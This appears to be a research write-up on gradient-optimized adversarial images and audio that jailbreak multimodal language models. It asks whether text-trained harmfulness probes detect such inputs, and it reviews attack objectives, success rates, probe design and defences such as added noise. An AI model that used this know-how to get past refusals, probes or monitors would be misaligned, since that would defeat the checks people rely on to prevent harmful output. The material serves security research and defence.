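# Adversarial images and audio against multimodal models guarded by harmfulness probes

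## How multimodal models take in images and sound, and how a harmfulness probe works

A multimodal model is a language model that accepts images, recordings or both alongside typed text. A user can photograph a circuit board and ask what is wrong with it, or ask a question aloud, and the model replies in words. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, such as for help making a weapon. The training is imperfect, and people keep finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give harmful output it would normally refuse. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, safety training is commonly strongest for text, which leaves images and audio as other routes for jailbreaks.

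Some developers add a second safeguard, a harmfulness probe. This is a small classifier that takes the model's activations (the vectors the model computes at each layer and token position while processing an input) and outputs a score for how harmful a request or exchange is. A high score can stop the reply or send the exchange to a slower check. A text-trained probe is a harmfulness probe trained only on activations from typed text. An adversarial image or recording is a file whose pixel or sample values someone has optimized to change a model's behaviour. Whether such a file can defeat both the model's training and the probe depends on how images and sound enter the model and on what the probe measures.

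### From pixels to the language model

LLaVA, an early open vision-language model, is a simple example of how a model takes in images. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built it by joining two existing networks: CLIP, an image encoder that turns a picture into a grid of feature vectors, and Vicuna, a language model. A single matrix W connects them. If Z is the encoder's output, the language model receives H = W·Z, a sequence of vectors, each the same length as the vectors it uses for words. LLaVA-1.5 replaces the matrix with a two-layer network. According to *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026), a picture of 336 × 336 pixels becomes a 24 × 24 grid, so it fills 576 positions in the input.

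A tokenizer cuts the typed question into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model looks up each token's vector in an embedding table. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes the joined input as one sequence, with the projected image vectors first and the word vectors after them. The same layers then process the whole sequence, and each layer produces one activation per position. Attention passes information from earlier positions to later ones, so the photograph affects the activations at the last typed word, and therefore both the reply and the score of a probe applied at that position.

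Researchers call this an adapter design because the small projection adapts pictures to an existing language model. Krojer and colleagues compared the activations at image positions with stored activations of words from about three million captions, and had a judge model decide whether the nearest words fitted that part of the picture. Averaged over 15 models and the layers they studied, the words fitted for 68% of image positions. The figure was 32% when they compared the same activations with the plain embedding table instead. Image activations thus resemble those of words in context, which helps explain why the design works surprisingly well and gives some reason to hope that a probe fitted on text will also work on pictures. The evidence is indirect, though, because the pictures were ordinary ones and matching a patch to a word like "clock" or "building" is very different from recognizing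 a harmful request.

Some newer adapter models feed image information into the language model at more than one layer. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a small network that merges each 2 × 2 block of image features into one visual token, and a mechanism named DeepStack that also feeds features from several encoder layers into several layers of the language model. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three ways of doing this among nine released models. In such models, some of the image information arrives only partway through the language model, and a probe attached to an earlier layer misses it.

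Models take in sound in much the same way as images. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the smaller models in Google's Gemma 4 family have an audio encoder that converts each 40-millisecond chunk of a recording into a continuous vector for the language model. The 12-billion-parameter model has no image or audio encoder. It cuts images into patches of 48 × 48 pixels and recordings into chunks of 640 samples, then uses lightweight projections to map these nearly raw values directly into the embedding space.

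What becomes of the encoder's work in that case? Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, found that the early layers take it over. They kept a picture or recording fixed, changed the material around it, and measured how far the activations at the image or audio positions moved. In Gemma 4 12B these hardly moved until about layer 12 of 48. A probe that used only those positions in the first quarter of the model would therefore have the picture with almost no trace of the question that came with it, and a request is often harmful only in the combination. (A photograph of a lock is harmless, and so are the words "how do I open this?")

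### Images as discrete tokens

The other main design, early fusion, maps every kind of input into one shared set of tokens. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) uses Meta's Chameleon as its example. In Chameleon, a separate network encodes the picture as 1,024 vectors and then replaces each vector with an entry from a fixed codebook, a step called quantization. Each entry has a number, as each word piece does, and the language model receives only these numbers.

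The term "early fusion" has no settled meaning. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) applies it even to LLaVA, because LLaVA combines the image and text before the first layer of its language model. The narrower sense, limited to models that quantize images, is more useful for discussing attacks, because what matters there is whether the pixels are quantized before they reach the model.

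Some recent models still use discrete designs. *LongCat-Next* (2026) presents a model that turns both images and audio into discrete tokens. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) extended an open Swiss text model in the same way, adding 131,072 codes for images and 4,096 for sound to its vocabulary of 131,072 text entries. They kept the architecture and continued training the existing text model, so the design does not require a model built from scratch.

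Quantization matters because it interferes with gradients. A gradient shows how much, and in which direction, a tiny change to each pixel value would shift some chosen quantity in the model's output. In an adapter model, every step from pixel to output is smooth enough to calculate this, so an attacker can follow the gradient and adjust all the pixels a little at a time. Typed text can't be adjusted this way because there is no half step from one word to the next. Quantization creates nearly the same problem for images. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the code unchanged and occasionally switches it to a different one, so the ordinary gradient carries no information.

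The quantization step makes attacks harder but does not prevent them. Rando and colleagues tried to get harmful answers from Chameleon, with full access to the model and no limit on how much they could change the image. When they replaced the quantization step with a smooth approximation, their images succeeded on about 70% of 80 test requests. With the model's real quantization, the better of their two variants succeeded on 47.5% and the other on none.

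### Access and budget

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through it. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model such as Gemma or LLaVA. With query-only access, also called black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the replies. If a probe guards the model, an attacker may have the model's weights but not the probe's.

The perturbation budget (ε) is the largest change allowed to any single pixel or audio sample. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, each value can change by at most 8, and the altered picture will look much like the original. A small budget matters when a person might look at the picture, but it matters less when the attacker is also the user and does not care how it looks, which is the case Rando and colleagues assumed.

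### The linear probe

In its simplest form a probe computes

s(x) = w·h(x) + b

Here x is the input, h(x) is the activation at a chosen layer and position, w is a weight vector of the same length as h(x), and b is a number. The dot product w·h(x) multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results, so it measures how far the activation extends in the direction w. The probe flags the input if the score s(x) exceeds a threshold τ.

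Fitting the probe means finding w and b from labelled examples. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) ran harmful and harmless requests through the model, collected the activations at one middle layer, and chose the weights that minimized cross-entropy, a standard penalty for confident wrong answers. Their findings informed probes that now run in user-facing versions of Google's Gemini. Let p be the score converted to a probability, and let y be 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one. The slope of the penalty with respect to w is then (p − y)·h. When a harmful example scores too low, a step of plain gradient descent adds some of its activation to w; when a harmless one scores too high, the step subtracts some. If w starts at zero, it ends as a weighted sum of the training activations, which in a text-trained probe all come from typed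 text.

A request has many tokens, each with its own activations, and a probe can combine these into one decision in several ways. The simplest probe in Kramár and colleagues' comparison averages the scores of all the tokens in the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic score the whole exchange token by token, including the reply as the model writes it. They smooth the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd value does not stop a harmless conversation. They also join the activations of all layers into one long vector, and found that probes on fewer layers did worse. Scoring the whole exchange rather than only the request means that an attacker has to keep the score down for as long as the harmful reply lasts.

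The threshold τ determines how many false alarms the operator accepts. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with chatbots, would score above it and be refused. A lower τ catches more attacks but also refuses more harmless conversations. A threshold set on typed conversations may have a higher or lower false positive rate on photographs.

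Probes are attractive mainly because they need so little computation. A separate guard model, a second language model that checks the first one's traffic, has to process every token from scratch. A probe reuses activations that the main model has already computed, and adds one multiplication and one addition per entry. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs a few hundred thousand operations per token, about four orders of magnitude fewer than the roughly eight billion needed by a guard model with 4 billion parameters. A probe also leaves the main model unchanged, unlike circuit breakers, a defence that retrains a model so that its internal representations break down when it starts to produce harmful content.

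Activations may not give a monitor much information that it could not get elsewhere. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained some monitors on a model's original run and others on runs of a paraphrased or reformatted transcript. The monitors trained on the original run did better, but they led the strongest alternative by at most 0.014 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their lead over monitors trained on paraphrased transcripts was larger, with scores of 0.96 against 0.88 in one test with the model Qwen3-14B. These monitors were more elaborate than linear probes and were trained to detect flattery of the user and hidden instructions, so the result may not hold for harmfulness. However, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a guard model made less similar mistakes than two guard models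 did, and that combining the probe with the guard model worked better than using either alone.

Probes are known to perform poorly on inputs unlike their training data. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short text prompts did badly on long ones, and they had to redesign the probe to fix this. Images differ from short text prompts even more than long text prompts do.

### Why two success rates are not enough

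The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains harmful output. When a probe guards the model, the attack must also avoid detection. The joint success rate is therefore the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains harmful output and the probe's score stays below its threshold on the same input. This rate cannot be calculated from the attack success rate and the probe's detection rate alone.

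Take 100 harmful requests. The attack succeeds on 60 of them, and the probe flags 60. Everything depends on which 60.

| Where the flags fall | Successes flagged | Successes not flagged (joint success) |
|---|---|---|
| On exactly the requests where the attack succeeds | 60 | 0 |
| With no relation to success | 36 | 24 |
| On all 40 failures, and on 20 successes | 20 | 40 |

If the attack succeeds on a share a of cases and the probe flags a share f, the joint success rate, meaning the share of cases where the attack succeeds and the probe does not flag it, lies between a − f (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of a and 1 − f. With both at 60%, the joint rate could be anywhere from 0%, a perfect defence, to 40%, a poor one. The only way to find the actual rate is to check both outcomes in each case.

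Papers also differ in what they count as a successful attack. Cunningham and colleagues report an attack success rate of about 1.4% for their all-layer probe. They count an attack as defeated if the probe fires at any point in the reply, so the figure is already a joint rate. However, they measured it on a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from human testers, not on inputs optimized against that probe. Judgements of harmfulness can also be wrong. Rando and colleagues had to filter out gibberish that their judge models sometimes counted as successful jailbreaks.

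An attacker who faces a guarded model thus needs one input x′ that makes the model produce harmful output while keeping s(x′) below τ. If the probe is good, these two goals conflict for typed text, since w came from activations that separate harmful typed requests from harmless ones. Images and recordings reach the same layers through a different input path, and the probe's training data included only text. Can a single image or recording achieve both goals?

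## Why an adversarial image behaves like an adjustable prompt

In an adapter model such as LLaVA, the language model receives a picture as a row of vectors in front of the vectors for the typed words. Changing the pixels therefore changes part of the prompt, and can change it by very small amounts. Such an input most closely resembles a soft prompt, which is a sequence of freely adjustable embedding vectors put in front of a model's input and tied to no real words. Developers use soft prompts to make a model do a new task well by adjusting only these vectors and leaving the model's weights alone. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) used the idea for an attack in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, and regarded optimizing an adversarial image as technically the same as tuning a prompt. That is nearly right, although an image gives the attacker less freedom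 than a soft prompt does.

### Searching over words and moving along a gradient

Suppose an attacker has a model's weights and wants to add 20 tokens to a request so that the model stops refusing it. The attacker can calculate a gradient for each added token's vector, but a small step in the direction it gives almost certainly won't reach another token's vector. The attacker has to switch to a different token, whose vector may be far away, and the gradient doesn't reliably predict the effect of such a large change.

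Text attacks therefore use the gradient only as a rough guide. The best known is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient, from 2023), which *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) credits as the first optimization-based jailbreak. GCG swaps single tokens. The attacker uses the gradient to pick possible replacements, then runs the model on hundreds of candidates to see which ones help. These trial runs take up most of the compute.

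An attacker can optimize an image without testing candidate changes one by one. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the derivative of the attacker's objective with respect to every pixel value. The attacker can then change all the values at once, in steps small enough for the gradient to remain accurate.

### The objective

Let x be the original picture, t the typed request, y a harmful answer of S tokens, and δ the change to the picture. The attacker looks for the δ that maximizes

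log p(y | x + δ, t) = Σₛ log p(yₛ | x + δ, t, y₁ … yₛ₋₁), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The model writes one token at a time, so the probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The condition on the right is the perturbation budget. Researchers rarely need to specify a whole answer. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, found that a model that began its reply with harmful output kept producing it without any further push. To make one image work on many requests, attackers sum the objective over several requests or several harmful texts.

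A little algebra shows why changes too small to notice can be enough. If gᵢ is the derivative of the objective with respect to pixel value i, a small perturbation changes the objective by about Σ gᵢδᵢ. Within the budget, the largest possible value of this sum is ε · Σ|gᵢ|, which the attacker gets by moving every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction helps. Each contribution is tiny, but there are hundreds of thousands of them and they all have the same sign. The contributions of random noise mostly cancel. With n pixel values and derivatives of similar size, random noise of the same strength typically has an effect √n times smaller, or about 580 times smaller for a picture of the size that LLaVA-1.5 accepts. So it is no surprise that a model can cope with a grainy photograph and still fail on an optimized one. (The approximation holds only for small steps, so attacks recalculate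 the gradient as they go.)

### The sizes in LLaVA-1.5

A colour image of 336 × 336 pixels has 338,688 values, three per pixel. LLaVA-1.5 turns it into 576 tokens. In the 7-billion-parameter version, each token is a vector of 4,096 numbers, so the image supplies about 2.36 million numbers to the language model.

At ε = 8/255, an 8-bit pixel value can move up or down by at most 8 steps, which gives it up to 17 possible settings (fewer if it starts near 0 or 255). A choice among 17 settings carries about 4.1 bits, compared with about 15 bits for a choice among 32,000 words and word pieces, a typical vocabulary for models of that generation.

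| What the attacker controls | Separate choices | Options for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typed suffix of 20 tokens | 20 | 32,000 | about 300 bits |
| Typed text as long as the image | 576 | 32,000 | about 8,600 bits |
| An image with ε = 8/255 | 338,688 | up to 17 | about 1.4 million bits |

The image's total is more than 4,000 times the suffix's and about 160 times that of a text that fills as many positions. Qi and colleagues made a similar count for MiniGPT-4, a model that compresses a picture into 32 tokens. With no limit on how much the pixels can change, there are about 10^362,507 possible pictures of the size it accepts, compared with at most 10^128 texts of 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000.

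These totals count possible inputs and don't measure an attack's strength, because a model treats most of the possible pictures alike. Even 20 tokens of text allow about 10^90 different suffixes, and some of them work as jailbreaks, but they are hard to find. The gradient matters more than the number of bits, although the number of values also matters because, as explained above, more small contributions can add up.

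### Why an image is a weaker control than a soft prompt

An attacker using a soft prompt of 576 vectors sets all 2.36 million numbers directly, while an attacker using an image sets 338,688 pixel values, from which the encoder and projector compute the vectors. The sets of vectors that images can produce therefore form a surface of at most 338,688 dimensions in a space with about seven times as many.

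The size of the encoder's output also limits the embeddings an image can produce. According to *X-LLaVA* (2024), the encoder outputs 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. The projector then expands each vector to the length of a word vector, so an image can reach at most a 1,024-dimensional part of the 4,096-dimensional embedding space at any one position. A small ε restricts the image further, to vectors that come from pictures close to the original.

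In LLaVA, a soft prompt can reproduce the effect of any image, because the attacker can copy the vectors that the image produces. Results obtained with soft prompts therefore give an upper limit on what images that produce the same number of vectors could do. Some of those results may be impossible to achieve with a real image, because not every soft prompt corresponds to one. The upper limit does not apply to models that use DeepStack, because some image features enter at later layers and a soft prompt at the input cannot supply them.

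The dimension counts don't settle how much the lost freedom hurts an attacker. The first experiments suggested that plenty was left.

### The experiments of 2023

Carlini and colleagues tested whether safety training holds up against inputs optimized to defeat it. They tried only to make a model produce a given toxic phrase, and they had full access to its weights. They first tried two existing text attacks, which could choose up to 30 tokens. The better attack succeeded at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, a model with safety training.

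Vicuna's apparent resistance to the text attacks was very weak evidence that it was robust, because the attacks themselves were poor. The researchers tested them on GPT-2, an older and easier target, using cases in which they knew from brute-force search that a solution existed. The better attack found a solution in only 11.1% of these cases, and in 30.6% when they gave it ten times as many tokens.

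With images, by contrast, the attack succeeded every time on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. The researchers set no effective limit on ε, started from random noise, and then measured how much the images had changed. The average distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) was 0.86 for LLaVA and between 2.5 and 3.9 for the others. The paper describes LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable, but these averages differ by a factor of 4.5 at most.

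The 100% success rate needs careful interpretation, because an attack counted as successful if the toxic phrase appeared anywhere in the output. One text attack counted even though Vicuna swore at the user, said it was joking, and was polite from then on. Getting a phrase out of a model is much easier than getting competent help with a crime. Still, since some input vectors could make these models misbehave, Carlini and colleagues sensibly conjectured that better text attacks could too, and GCG soon confirmed this.

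Qi and colleagues tried something closer to a usual jailbreak. They optimized one image to make MiniGPT-4 likely to produce 66 hateful sentences, then paired it with 40 harmful instructions not used in the optimization. They sampled ten replies to each instruction and judged them by hand. They also optimized a 32-token text, the same length as the image, for the same objective. The percentages below are the shares of replies that complied.

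| Input added to the instruction | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| Adversarial image, ε = 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Adversarial image, ε = 32/255 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 |
| Adversarial image, ε = 64/255 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 |
| Adversarial image, no limit | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |
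| Optimized text, no limit | 58.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 |

The 66 sentences contained only hatred of particular groups and of humanity in general, yet the model also became more likely to write disinformation and to help with violence. The image seems to have made the model generally more likely to comply with harmful requests, much as a tuned prompt would, and not just to repeat the sentences.

MiniGPT-4 was an easy target because it already complied with half of the violent requests with an ordinary image. But an adversarial image also affected a version of LLaVA built on Llama 2, which had much stronger safety training, raising the share of toxic continuations from 9.2% to 52.3% in an automated test.

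A larger budget did not always help, but the last column is too noisy to support much of a conclusion about this. Its values are all multiples of 1/30, which is consistent with a sample of 30 replies, ten for each of three instructions.

The text attack did worse than every adversarial image in three of the four categories, and for disinformation it beat only the image with the smallest budget. For violence, it made the model less compliant. It also took about 12 times as much computation. But Qi and colleagues warned that better text search methods might narrow the gap.

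### A comparison with a stronger text attack

Rando and colleagues (2024) compared image attacks with GCG on Chameleon-7B, which had its ordinary safety training and no added defences. They optimized a separate input for each of 80 harmful requests. Both attacks had white-box access and the same kind of objective, and the images had no perturbation budget. The two variants of the image attack succeeded on 71.3% and 70.0% of the requests, and GCG succeeded on 63.8%. Without an attack, the success rate was 2.5%.

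That is 57 and 56 requests out of 80, against 51, and a gap of five or six could easily be chance. The difference in computation is more convincing. The researchers roughly estimated that a successful image took a little over a third as much computation as a successful text, even though the image attack adjusted 1,024 tokens and GCG only 20. They had not tuned either method for efficiency.

The gap was wider for inputs meant to work on many requests. A single input optimized on ten other requests succeeded on 72.5% of the 80 requests with the better image variant and 50.0% with GCG.

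They also measured perplexity, which expresses how improbable a model finds a sequence of tokens. Some defences reject prompts with high perplexity, because optimized text tends to look like gibberish. GCG raised the average perplexity per token by 2.5 compared with a clean prompt. The images lowered it by a little over 1 compared with prompts that contained ordinary pictures, so a filter of this kind would find nothing odd about them. (Circuit breakers, on the other hand, stopped nearly all of these images.)

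All the success rates so far come from a modified Chameleon. The real model's quantization gives no useful gradient, because a small change to a pixel usually leaves the code unchanged. The researchers therefore replaced the quantization with a smooth substitute, and they kept the substitute when they measured the 71.3% and 70.0% success rates.

With the real tokenizer restored, the variant at 70.0% fell to 0%, while the variant at 71.3% kept 47.5%. The first variant's stand-in fed vectors straight into the language model's embedding space. Its failure illustrates the limit on soft prompts, because vectors that jailbreak the model need not match any code that an image can produce. The second variant's stand-in used blends of existing codes, so more of its effect survived.

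Typed tokens do not go through the image tokenizer, so there is no reason to expect GCG's 63.8% to drop. On Chameleon as Meta released it, optimized text therefore appears to beat optimized images, by 51 requests to 38. The 72.5% for a single image came from the same variant whose images stopped working under the real tokenizer when the researchers made a separate image for each request.

Newer work on image tokenizers gives reason to doubt that discrete tokens are a good defence. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) tested several recent tokenizers at budgets much smaller than those in the jailbreak studies. They tried to make systems built on these tokenizers misclassify pictures, with white-box access to the whole system. With UniTok, one of the tokenizers, average accuracy over three image sets fell from 84.1% on ordinary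 pictures to 0.0% at ε = 2/255. For FuseLIP, a model that embeds images and text together, average accuracy over four tasks fell from 77.3% to 4.0% at the same budget.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also changed the tokens with access only to the tokenizer's encoder, and could make a language model give a caption of their choice without access to that model. This is possible because a vector close to the border between two codes needs only a slight push to cross it. These results show that small pixel changes can still reach the language model despite quantization, which mainly makes the attacker's gradient less reliable. They do not show that a discrete model would give harmful answers at ε = 2/255, because a jailbreak is harder to cause than misclassification or a false caption.

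### Whether images still have the advantage

Images should continue to take less compute to optimize than text on any adapter model with public weights, because this advantage comes from the model's design. It is much less clear whether images also succeed more often, since none of the 2025 and 2026 studies described here optimized both an image and a text on the same recent model and compared the two.

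*Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest success rates for images. The researchers had white-box access to four open models and optimized one image per model to make that model comply with any request. With the better of two versions of the attack, Llama-3.2-Vision gave harmful output for 65.0% of requests, Qwen2-VL for 72.9%, LLaVA-1.5 for 87.3% and Phi-3.5-Vision for 93.4%. With a text suffix made with GCG, the rates were 24% to 40%.

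The images' large lead may partly reflect how the attacks were made, since each image was made for the model it attacked, while the suffix was meant for use across models. The results also depended heavily on the details of the image attack. The other version reached only 20.5% on Phi-3.5-Vision, less than the suffix did. The budgets ran from 0.1 to 0.5, which is between 3 and 16 times the 8/255 used in the calculation above if pixel values go from 0 to 1. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

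Rahmatullaev and colleagues also found that saving an adversarial image in an ordinary 8-bit format, which rounds the pixel values, could break the attack until they accounted for the rounding. *FORCE* (Lin, Paren and colleagues, 2025) tested this fragility in LLaVA-1.5 at ε = 32/255 and found that a further pixel change of 0.03 in the wrong direction was enough to stop a successful image from working. The researchers then blended the adversarial image's activations with those of an ordinary picture, one layer at a time. At layer 31 the attack still worked with 40% of the ordinary picture's activations mixed in, but at layer 11 it needed more than 90% of its own. An adversarial image is thus an adjustable prompt that has to be set very precisely, especially in the earlier layers.

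Such images often fail on models other than the one they were made for, and FORCE is a method for making them transfer better. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares these images with GCG suffixes optimized on Mistral-7B, a text model. The percentages are attack success rates on a set of malicious instructions.

| Target model | GCG text | Standard image attack | FORCE image attack |
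|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral) | 74 | 61 | 69 |
| InstructBLIP | 53 | 84 | 92 |
| Idefics3 | 34 | 53 | 64 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 13 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5 | 5 | 11 |

Images do much better than text on two models and slightly better on Qwen2.5-VL, while text does better on the other two. The suffixes probably had an advantage on LLaVA-1.6, which contains a Mistral language model. The low figures throughout the last two rows are more striking, and Qwen2.5-VL is the only model in the table from 2025. Someone with white-box access to it would surely do better than 11%, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

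Large benchmarks have not filled this gap. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) covers 13 attacks and models as recent as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-VL, but it ran the five gradient-based attacks only on MiniGPT-4, a model from 2023. On that model, the image attack of Qi and colleagues succeeded on 47.9% of requests, counting only answers that were harmful, relevant and reasonably detailed. The most successful of the five, which optimized the image and text together, reached 62.9%. Gradient attacks cannot be run on GPT-5 and the other closed models, but the benchmark also included Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, whose weights are public.

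*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) compares jailbreaks that put their message in pictures with typed versions of the same jailbreaks on six recent models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. The attacks need only query access and use no gradients. Claude Haiku 4.5 was considerably more vulnerable to a cipher in a picture than to the same cipher in text. Another attack used harmless placeholder words whose real meaning the model had to work out from the context. Two Qwen3-VL models were more vulnerable to this kind of substitution in a picture than in typed text. But analogies worked better in typed form on all six models.

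Since the model has to read and understand these pictures, the results are evidence about how well safety training covers images, not about how easily an attacker could follow a gradient. People often confuse the two. Developers can improve coverage by including more pictures in safety training, and the mixed results on the six models suggest that coverage already varies a good deal between developers. An attacker can follow a gradient because the input is continuous, and that would remain true even if a model refused harmful pictures as reliably as harmful text.

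## What is different when the input is sound

An attacker who has a model's weights can use gradients to adjust the samples of a recording, just as they can adjust the pixels of an image. Sound differs from images in how the model condenses it and in how it can change before reaching the model.

### From a waveform to the language model

A digital recording is a waveform, a series of measurements of air pressure. Older voice assistants pass it to a speech recognizer, and a language model then reads the transcript. There, a perturbation can only change the words of the transcript, so a probe trained on text still gets ordinary text. But newer audio-language models skip the transcript and process the sound directly, as Chen, Wang and colleagues explain in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026).

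*Sparse Tokens Suffice* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps for processing audio. The model converts the waveform into a spectrogram, a grid showing how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. Convolution layers shorten the grid along the time axis into a sequence of frames, which the encoder's attention layers process. A projector then maps the result into the word embedding space, according to *The Alignment Curse* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which uses Qwen2.5-Omni as its example.

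Many of these models use the encoder from Whisper, an OpenAI speech recognizer. In these models, ten seconds of speech at 16 kHz (16,000 samples per second) shrinks as follows.

| Stage | Size for ten seconds |
|---|---|
| Waveform | 160,000 samples |
| Spectrogram | 1,000 time steps × 128 bands = 128,000 values |
| Encoder frames | about 500 |
| Words spoken, at an ordinary pace | about 25 |

Each frame thus covers 320 new samples, compared with 588 pixel values for each image token in LLaVA-1.5. Some models condense sound much further. The spoken requests in Fang and colleagues' tests averaged 229 frames in Qwen2.5-Omni and LLaMA-Omni but 60 in Qwen3-Omni. At Qwen3-Omni's rate, ten seconds of sound would give about 130 frames.

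The attacker has about as much room to alter a sound clip as a picture. If samples run from −1 to 1 and ε is 0.01, a 16-bit sample can take up to 655 values, or about 9.4 bits. Ten seconds of audio then give about 1.5 million bits, close to the 1.4 million for a LLaVA-1.5 picture at ε = 8/255. This is again only a count of possible inputs, and the spectrogram discards some of the information.

A typed request of 25 words fills perhaps 35 positions, while the audio frames of the spoken version fill hundreds. A probe that averages its scores over the whole request will therefore depend mostly on the audio positions, even if a typed instruction comes with the recording.

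### What a perturbation has to survive

An attacker who uploads a file for their own use can ignore most of the constraints below. These constraints matter more when the attacker wants to fool another listener or when the sound has to travel through the air.

Researchers measure audibility as the ratio of the recording's energy to the perturbation's, in decibels (dB). Every additional 20 dB makes the perturbation's amplitude ten times smaller, so at 60 dB it is a thousandth of the recording's. The ratio is only a rough guide to what people hear, because loud sounds mask quieter ones close to them in pitch and time. Noise that is inaudible during a vowel may be obvious in a pause. The budget ε ignores masking because it sets the same limit on the change to every sample. Attacks on speech recognizers have used masking to hide perturbations since at least 2019, but *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak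 Live?* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies a jailbreak that limits only the largest change to a sample.

Adversarial perturbations can survive playback, even though the loudspeaker and microphone distort the recording and the room adds echoes. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes a test in which 100 utterances went from a loudspeaker to a smartphone and then to a speech recognizer. The recognizer got 7% of the words wrong with clean recordings and 78% with adversarial ones. However, attacks that work over the air are usually audible, as Protopopov (2026) notes in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*.

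Making a model mishear is easier than making it give harmful answers. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) reports that optimized noise, played from a laptop and recorded on a phone, degraded Qwen2-Audio's output much more than random noise of similar strength did. The attack did not target a particular output. Some researchers have also designed jailbreaks for playback. In *GRM*, Wang, Na and colleagues (2026) describe *AudioJailbreak* (2025) as a reusable perturbation for use over the air, but they did not test their own attack through a loudspeaker.

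Lossy compression could be a bigger obstacle to inaudible attacks. Formats such as MP3 save space by discarding sounds that people wouldn't notice, and an inaudible perturbation has to consist of such sounds. It is still unclear how much compression weakens jailbreak recordings, but an experiment by Chen, Kim and colleagues shows that losing part of a perturbation can make an attack much less successful. When they removed the highest of eight frequency bands from the perturbation, the success rate on Qwen2-Audio fell from 76.7% to 5.4%. A traditional telephone line would also remove that band.

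A telephone line might not stop an attacker who planned for it. In a small pilot with 20 requests, new perturbations optimized to use only a random half or so of the time-frequency grid succeeded 86% of the time on average. Perturbations confined to one or two of the bands tested succeeded only 0% to 40% of the time. A finished perturbation seems to need nearly all its parts, but an attacker who knows in advance which parts will be removed can often find another that works without them.

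The last constraint is the speech tokenizer, which some models use to turn sound into discrete tokens. This blocks the ordinary gradient, as Chameleon's image codes do. Chen, Wang and colleagues found a way to estimate a useful gradient anyway. They attacked 13 models, including some that use tokenizers, with white-box access and control over only the recording, not the user's instructions. Their perturbations resembled the natural echo of a room. Average success rates for six kinds of misbehaviour ranged from 79% to 96%.

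These were prompt injections, in which a third party plants instructions the user never gave, such as to search the web or send an email. A model may have no safety training against such actions, so the figures don't measure how often it would give harmful answers. But given these figures, it is hard to rely on a speech tokenizer as a defence.

### SpeechGuard and its added-noise defence

As far as its researchers knew, *SpeechGuard* (Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues at Amazon, 2024) was the first study to jailbreak models of this kind with optimized sound. They built four speech models from two open language models, Flan-T5 and Mistral-7B, and gave them safety training. They tested the models on 360 recordings of people reading harmful questions aloud. With white-box access and a separate perturbation for each recording, the attack succeeded on 93% to 97% of the questions that a model had handled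 safely before the attack. Random noise succeeded on at most 7.3%.

The perturbations were barely perceptible, at 62 to 68 dB on average. Peri and colleagues set no formal limit on their size because the attack succeeded with changes so small that a limit would have had no effect.

Their defence was to add random noise to every recording before the model processed it. Speech encoders cope well with noise, and the researchers hoped it would drown out the perturbation. Noise at 60 dB cut the attacks' success rates from between 90% and 94% to between 3% and 8%, and noise at 24 dB cut them to 2.5% or less. The paper describes the loss of helpfulness as minimal, but that seems generous, because the best model's share of helpful answers to harmless questions fell from 81% to 69% with noise at 30 dB, and to 73% at 60 dB.

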